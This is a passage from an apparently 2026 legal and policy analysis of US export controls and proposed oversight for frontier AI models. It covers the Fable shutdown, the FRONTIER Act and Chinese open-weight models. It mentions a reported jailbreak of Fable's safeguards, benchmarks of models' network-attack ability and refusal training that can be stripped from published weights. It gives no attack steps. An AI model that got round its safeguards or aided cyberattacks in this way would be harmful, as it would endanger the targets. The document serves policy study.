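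A second argument concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this with Claude. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, the government could argue that giving access to the model gradually releases the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing chatbots to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not matter for object code, it is hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot. Distillation may be easier than reverse engineering, but the designer using a chatbot for her email is not distilling the model.

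The government's strongest theory is that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that if Fable tells someone abroad how to build a cyberattack tool covered by the EAR, the answer may be information necessary to develop that tool. This theory avoids the dispute over access, because Anthropic sends the answer to the user. The sentence about technology in the 2014 opinion supports it. The US control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", but makes exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, which are much of what defenders use these models for.

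The three theories lead to different results for different people:

| If the controlled technology is… | French engineer in San Francisco who handles the weights | Designer in Toronto with an email | Spy abroad who obtains attack code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Probably needs a licence | No licence | No licence |
| Certain dangerous answers | Depends on the answer | No licence | Probably needs a licence |
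| The model, which any access releases | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Only the last theory supports all of Lutnick's letter, and it conflicts most with BIS's earlier guidance. The government could defend the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that nobody could trust Fable's filters to hold back the dangerous answers. The legal question would then become the factual one on which the two sides disagreed. This defense also fits badly with the 2016 rule, because an answer that Fable has not yet given is at most potential access to technology.

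When Commerce began to relax the order on 26 June, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Commerce's legal case was strongest for those who worked with the weights, but the exemption made practical sense because the company needed some of them to fix the safeguards.

Some US export controls apply even when nothing is exported. The 2009 opinion warned that a cloud service outside the EAR could still need a licence if the provider knew that it would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. The 2018 Act also controls Americans' support for foreign military-intelligence services. A letter based on those controls could have barred Anthropic from serving these agencies, which is closer to what Lutnick said he feared, but it would not have supported a ban on the designer in Toronto.

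### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) says Legion wanted access restored during the case to prevent the destruction of its business.

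Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Congress exempted decisions under that statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a US agency. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order or had violated the Constitution, roughly what FedEx had failed to show, and not just that Commerce had reasoned badly or ignored evidence.

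The dispute over remote access gives Legion a better argument than FedEx had. FedEx objected to how strictly Commerce applied a power it clearly had, while Legion can point to BIS's own opinions that a service like this one is not an export. Legion's argument that Fable and its answers are "informational materials" is weaker. The President may not restrict such materials under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, but Lutnick relied on the export statute, which has no such exemption.

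No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to stop. Legion can reply that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose them. Courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant could easily resume the disputed conduct, though Legion would probably need to show that a new order was likely. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the question of whether access is an export will stay open until the government sends another letter.

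### A fast order with no published test

The letter's great advantage was speed. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials believed, an ordinary rule with months of public comment would have come too late, and a contract clause would have bound only the Pentagon's suppliers. Within hours, Commerce stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users, including users in the EU, without having to prove a breach of any safety duty. The order worked because Anthropic could cut off access to both models itself. It didn't restrict the other models that, by Anthropic's account, could produce the same results.

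The order was also very imprecise. It was meant for foreigners but cut off Americans too, partly because, under BIS's advice since 2009, companies had no export-control reason to record their customers' nationality. The reported bypass concerned Fable, but Mythos went offline as well, and Glasswing partners lost a tool they had been using to repair software. Mythos came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. Its customers were few enough for Commerce to approve by name, which is how export licensing normally works, but Commerce could not have done the same for everyone who used Fable.

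Developers had no way to look up in advance which kind of jailbreak would lead to a letter. The four House members asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against it, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

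Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That view seems at odds with the order, but the researchers may have reached it after 12 June, so it does not prove that officials ignored their own experts. Commerce has not published a dated written assessment, which would have settled the question.

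Anthropic had little chance to contest the decision before it took effect. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A court case would have taken longer than the company could wait, especially as it was preparing to go public, and the government had little reason to hurry while Fable was offline. This left Anthropic in a weak position to refuse to make a promise about future models.

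The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government can suspend a widely used model. Two committees in each chamber would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened this order, which lasted eighteen days. The written finding would probably have helped more, because Anthropic could have answered a stated claim and Congress could have checked whether it also applied to other companies' models.

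It might have protected the government as well. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, so some observers suspected retaliation. Sacks's account gives a legitimate reason for the order, but without a published standard or finding, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce would have treated another company's model the same way.

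## US attempts at a standing procedure for frontier models

The letter that took Fable offline on 12 June did not follow any published test, although President Trump had signed an order on testing advanced AI models ten days earlier. The order concerns "frontier" models, the usual term in Washington for general-purpose models that match or exceed the best ones available. In December 2026, the order was still the only standing federal procedure for such models, and its details were secret. Congress had several proposals for a public procedure but had not enacted any.

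### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave several agencies sixty days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and codebreaking, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". No other ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at finding software flaws would not be covered.

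The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, with three stages:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

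An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the technology industry. But the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public waits after that.

The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer has no appeal under the order if officials decide that its model is covered or object to a partner it wants.

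A direct test of hacking ability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, but because the test is secret, developers cannot apply it themselves and have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government was already asking for a staged release five weeks before the framework was due. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's announcement that the government had requested this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.

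The risk-analysis firm RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one.

A week later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. If CNBC's two unnamed sources were right, the government had already gone beyond the order, which describes the choice as joint.

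### The framework stays secret

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

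In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested information about the framework, including which companies were taking part and its legal authority. On 1 September it sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon sent 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides also reached an agreement in September. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

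Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the hacking test would let developers train their models to pass it and might reveal to attackers which skills the NSA worries about most. That does not explain why the government would hide its legal authority or the list of companies. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does stop them, it could conflict with the European Commission's power to demand access to a model for testing.

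The government may also have cut back on publishing test results. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Sen. Budd asked the White House about reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings. Those findings would help outsiders judge whether the models the government restricts are more dangerous than those it doesn't.

### Is this licensing?

Many observers with different politics think the voluntary system is licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The government had taken Fable offline on 12 June, so when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar letter. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation,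 a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, also says the order created an involuntary system of prior approval.

After Fable went offline, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic. The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 makes that explanation less likely. It suggests a wider policy, as Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, although a feud could still have affected how harshly officials treated Anthropic.

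A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not approve releases, and the order rules out licensing. In the administration's favour, nobody has shown that OpenAI would have faced a legal penalty for refusing the request, and a developer can have its own reasons for starting with a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April without any order. But Altman's reaction makes it hard to believe that OpenAI would have chosen the delay. The administration's account would be much more convincing if a developer had refused a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences.

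An article in Just Security argued in June that the government could not lawfully require permits for models without a statute, and that the order did not invoke one. Commerce invoked the export statute against Anthropic days later, but whether that statute covers access to a model remains disputed. The informal system avoids this dispute as long as companies agree to requests, because a court then has no order to review.

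A developer that agrees to wait under the June order is not entitled to the reasons or the usual deadline that applicants for an export licence get. A real licensing system would give developers both.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

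The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over the internet, even if the item never crosses a border. BIS would decide when to require one and would not need to find that a particular model could cause a catastrophe. A company could challenge BIS in court only on the same narrow grounds that Legion has now, because the bill works through the 2018 export statute.

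The bill mainly addresses rented chips, and its effect on models is less clear. BIS repealed its control-list entry for model weights in November, so to control models it would have to write a new entry or send another letter to an individual company. If it did either, a developer might need a licence to serve even the designer in Toronto. The bill would therefore settle much of the legal dispute over Fable in the government's favour without giving developers any test to meet.

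### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It too lapses if this Congress does not pass it.

The bill is a kind of risk-tier regulation, but it mostly sorts companies, while the AI Act sorts systems and models. The amounts below cover three years and include a company's affiliates.

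| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an outside audit every year |
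| Very large developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Companies in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. The verifiers are private organisations that must show they are independent of the AI industry. They get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and check whether a company's safety measures are adequate, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. This standard is awkward because a verifier has to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and a developer can justify more risk by promising more benefits.

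A bad report does not stop a release by itself. But if a verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a verifier's report. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model as follows:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
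- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
- Every order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a serious attack or crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists today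 even if the harm may be years away, so the Secretary would have less to prove than the word "imminent" suggests.

The dispute over Fable shows how much would depend on the bill's definitions. Anthropic said eight other models could produce the same attack code as Fable, which would support an argument that Fable's help was already "publicly available". But the bill's exception for public information covers only information people can get from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that rival chatbots do not count. Anthropic would at least have received a written finding to dispute, but the provisional order could still have kept Fable offline for 45 days, longer than the actual shutdown.

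The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protection is important but may have a gap. A future Secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that an export restriction falls outside the bill. To prevent this, Congress would probably have to specify how the bill and export control law interact.

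Supporters like that the bill does not write technical tests into law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because verifiers can change their methods as models change. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work. Revocation matters because verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits. They would also compete for developers' business, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one.

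The compute threshold is less flexible. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes, the official in charge could raise it but not lower it. The bill directs the official to consider advances in efficiency, but these usually reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, although states could still regulate how people use AI. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, argued in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that uniform rules are better than a different set in each state. An earlier draft would have overridden much more state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the broader override made it harmful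 overall. The Act's narrower clause partly meets this objection, but states would still lose the power to act first if federal verification failed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones. The proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if their developers earned or spent enough on AI (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately. Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the June proposals, but many safety advocates thought it was much weaker. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

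Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators to assess developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

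To block the model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

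Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order first and defend it later, but under Anthropic's draft the government must win in court before it can block a model. The draft would have protected Anthropic better in June, because Fable would presumably have stayed online until a judge ruled. It would also have left a truly dangerous model online until then. The draft requires the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

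The evaluators are another weak point because they could certify themselves, and the draft never lets Commerce set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override the power of state lawmakers and courts to suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk, so they could not step in.

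Hashim does find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, such as provisions on developers' security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon and Commerce gives it a good reason to distrust officials who can act alone, but that supports quick court review more than letting evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after the criticism. Its head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

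### Who should be able to stop a model?

Supporters of a statutory power to stop models argue that the government has shown it will act in an emergency with or without clear rules, so Congress can only choose whether the rules are public. A law could require a written reason, a time limit and court review, all of which the Center for American Progress recommends in some form. It could also make every large developer take the same tests. Under a voluntary system, a developer that skips them can release its model sooner than a careful rival. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order has many of the right parts but should have made them mandatory.

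A second group would regulate developers at home and leave exports of models mostly open. A model that can be used to attack a hospital is dangerous wherever the attacker is, so it makes sense to fix the model before it is released. Foreign customers would also have less reason to fear that the US government might cut off their access. RANE warns that limits on the release and export of American models could help Chinese developers win those customers. This approach works less well against a hostile state that wants a model for its own military. A safeguard that stops most criminals may not stop an intelligence service, and a safe model can still be useful for planning a war. The approach would probably still need some controls on particular foreign users.

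The third view is that the government should have no power to decide which models people can use. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who stand between a company and its revenue can demand concessions from it. They might first ask for reasonable safety measures and later for political control over a model's answers. The Center for American Progress, which wants a law, has a similar fear that officials could give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. The concern about concessions is realistic, since in the June dispute Anthropic promised to work with the government on future models to get Fable back.

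The First Amendment may also limit what Congress can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include the protections that speech would get.

If Congress does nothing, officials can still control releases by using export law or making a request that a company is afraid to refuse. People who want the government to have no such control therefore also need a new law, one that takes powers away. They might accept the FRONTIER Act's clause on exclusive powers but reject the emergency orders that come with it.

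### How the designs compare with the AI Act

The EU's AI Office can first ask questions, then test a model, and reserve a recall for the most serious cases. The American designs have fewer steps, and most of these designs cover stopping a model in more detail than correcting it.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | What the government must show | What a company can challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
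| June executive order | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; taking part is voluntary | No public standard | Nothing under the order itself |
| Remote Access Security Act | A foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet | BIS | No finding about a particular model's danger | Mainly whether BIS had the power |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary finding, then a written one | The order, at a hearing and then in court |
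| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk from one of three causes | A federal court | Its whole case, before any order | The government's case, before any order |
| AI Act | Duties on a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission | More for some measures than for others | The decision, before the EU's Court of Justice |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the European system. Besides the verifiers' regular reports, officials could demand an assessment after an incident or major change to a model. An emergency order could apply to only some users or require particular safeguards, so the Secretary would not always have to take a model offline.

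The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most on unreleased models. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary restrict a model's development and internal use before its release. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire unless the Secretary renews them, whereas the AI Act's article on recalls sets no end date.

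The executive order gives the US government a regular chance to try a model before its release, which the AI Act does not provide. But the NSA needs the developer's agreement for that access, while the Commission can demand access once a model is on the EU market.

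## Chinese open-weight models under three legal systems

The Commerce Department could force Fable offline in June because Anthropic ran every copy of it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, launched its Kimi K3 model as an online service on 16 July 2026, then gave up that kind of control by publishing the weights on 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware can now run K3 without dealing with the company.

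According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scores close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests and beats both at finding obscure facts on the web. Some of Fable's scores may be too low, because it fell back to a substitute on 35 per cent of the tasks in one long programming test. Axios cautioned on launch day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 does real work.

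### The British and American tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US testing centre, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) four days before the weights came out. The assessment relied mainly on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It also gets credit for earlier stages, such as reproducing a crash or reading memory that should be off limits. In the last stage, the model runs code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target.

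The other test is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model before it | Leading US models, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

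*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench, and *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) gives GLM-5.2's score of zero. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the testers concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

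The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions on sale would have done worse. K3's safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The assessment did not compare K3 as published with Fable with its filters running, which would be the useful comparison for a criminal choosing a model. K3's overall rating is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

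The Americans' lead did not last long. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

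On one of those networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Neither finished the hardest network. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

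About five months after the US Commerce Department required a licence to give Mythos 5 to any foreigner, anyone could download a model about as good at hacking. Anthropic had stronger models by then, but Mythos 5 was the one the government had tried to restrict.

### Filing a model in China

Chinese law puts most of its duties on services offered to the public in mainland China. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The regulator had accepted more than 700 filings by the end of 2025. An app that calls a model someone else has filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

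The company starts by testing itself against a national standard:

- It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and draws 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- From a separate set of questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95 per cent.
- From a set that it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. A company therefore can't pass by making its model avoid everything sensitive.

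The regulator's provincial office then checks the paperwork, tries out the model and passes the file to Beijing.

The 31 risks start with content that incites subversion of the state and also include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of other people's rights. They mostly concern the content of answers. The standard does not measure how well a model can break into a network, so K3 could pass every test in it and still perform as it did in AISI's and CAISI's evaluations.

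The measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China. Moonshot has to comply for the chatbot it runs in China, but posting weights on a foreign website is not clearly a service to the Chinese public. If a company in Brazil downloads K3 and removes its safeguards, no Chinese filing duty applies to its modified copy.

### China's export catalogue

China controls technology exports separately, through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. To export a restricted technology, a company first applies to the provincial commerce department, before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer. If the department agrees, the company signs the contract and then applies for the export licence.

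In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including speech synthesis, personalised recommendation based on data analysis, and "AI interactive interface technology". The last entry mentions speech recognition and "interactive understanding", which an official could read broadly enough to cover a chatbot. The July 2025 revision still had no entry naming large language models or their weights.

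Beijing does not appear to have applied the catalogue to the weights of any model. The definition of a technology export would make this difficult, because it covers transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload is not ordinarily any of these. The catalogue would be slightly easier to apply to K3 than to most models, because Moonshot signs paid agreements with large hosting companies.

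The catalogue has mattered more in sales of companies. The 2020 additions came while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose main asset is a recommendation algorithm. In 2023 the Chinese commerce ministry said that a sale would involve exporting technology and need a licence. The deal that closed in January 2026 left ByteDance owning the algorithm and licensing it to the new American venture.

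Manus, which makes an AI agent, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase under China's foreign investment rules and told the parties to undo it. Beijing therefore did not have to decide whether Manus's software was on the export list.

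Beijing could still decide to stop the next open model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries using Chinese open models as insurance against American pressure would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. Moonshot has staff, offices and bank accounts in China, so an order not to publish would probably work, but it would not affect copies of K3 already on other people's machines.

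### Why the EAR let go of published weights

American export controls are a poor fit for K3 because they govern what leaves the United States, and K3 came in from outside. If a company in Ohio sent its copy to someone abroad, the EAR would normally apply, but K3 falls under the exemption for published software because posting a file on a public website is one way to publish it.

K3 probably still qualifies as published software, even though its licence restricts some commercial use. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (clause quoted in full in Willison, 2026). Software counts as published only if people may pass it on freely, and the clause does not forbid anyone to share a copy.

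The exemption has a practical basis. If an Ohio company needed a licence to send K3 to Turkey, the Turkish customer would download it elsewhere, and the rule would affect only the Ohio company. BIS accepted this reasoning even in 2025, when it left published weights out of its control-list entry.

If the Ohio company trains K3 further and keeps the new weights private, the EAR cover them because they are unpublished. But no entry has named weights since BIS repealed the one that did in November, so the company would normally need a licence only because of the customer, the use or an embargo.

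### Procurement bans, blacklists and import rules

The US government has restricted Chinese models most in its own purchasing. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and agencies can ask for exceptions. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, one of the two statutes the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

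The order names DeepSeek but not Moonshot, although Moonshot's K3 came out the week before the order's date. It also does not cover national security systems, which have their own rules. China's commerce ministry nevertheless described it as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies" and called it an abuse of national security, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

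Congress may widen the ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot. It would also cover "derivative models" that others make from those developers' models by further training or distillation. A separate House bill would bar every federal agency from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

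Adding a company to the Entity List would achieve less than its reputation suggests, because a listing restricts what Americans may send to the company. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software but would not stop an American from downloading K3. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

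To restrict downloads or hosting, the US government would need either sanctions or the Commerce Department's power to block technology transactions with "foreign adversary" companies. Commerce used the transaction power in 2024 to ban Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker. Both powers generally rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks downloading an open model might count as an exempt transfer of information, though courts have not settled the question.

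Moonshot may have weakened its protection with the $20 million clause. Almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that revenue, so it has to sign a contract with Moonshot and probably share its income. A contract and a payment look much more like a transaction than a download does. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, an American host could no longer lawfully keep the agreement. A hospital that ran K3 on its own machines for its own staff would have no such agreement, and the government would have to argue that the download itself was a prohibited dealing.

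Even a ban that succeeded in stopping American hosts from offering K3 would protect Americans mainly from the risks of using it, such as hidden flaws or dependence on a Chinese supplier. It would not stop a criminal in another country from using K3 to attack an American hospital.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act imposes fewer obligations on providers of open models than on providers of closed ones. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, need not prepare the technical documentation required of other providers. If it is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption exists because publication already gives other companies much of the information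 they would otherwise need from the documentation.

K3's licence probably disqualifies it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence is not open-source for this purpose if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, as K3's $20 million clause does. Moonshot seems aware of the distinction, since Willison notes that it consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

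The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to inspect but no less dangerous, and removes most ways of correcting a mistake. According to AISI, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban abusers, improve filters or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works at first, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

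Whether K3 is over the Act's compute threshold depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on. Using the formula for training compute, with the 104 billion parameters that K3 uses per token, it reaches 10²⁵ operations at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

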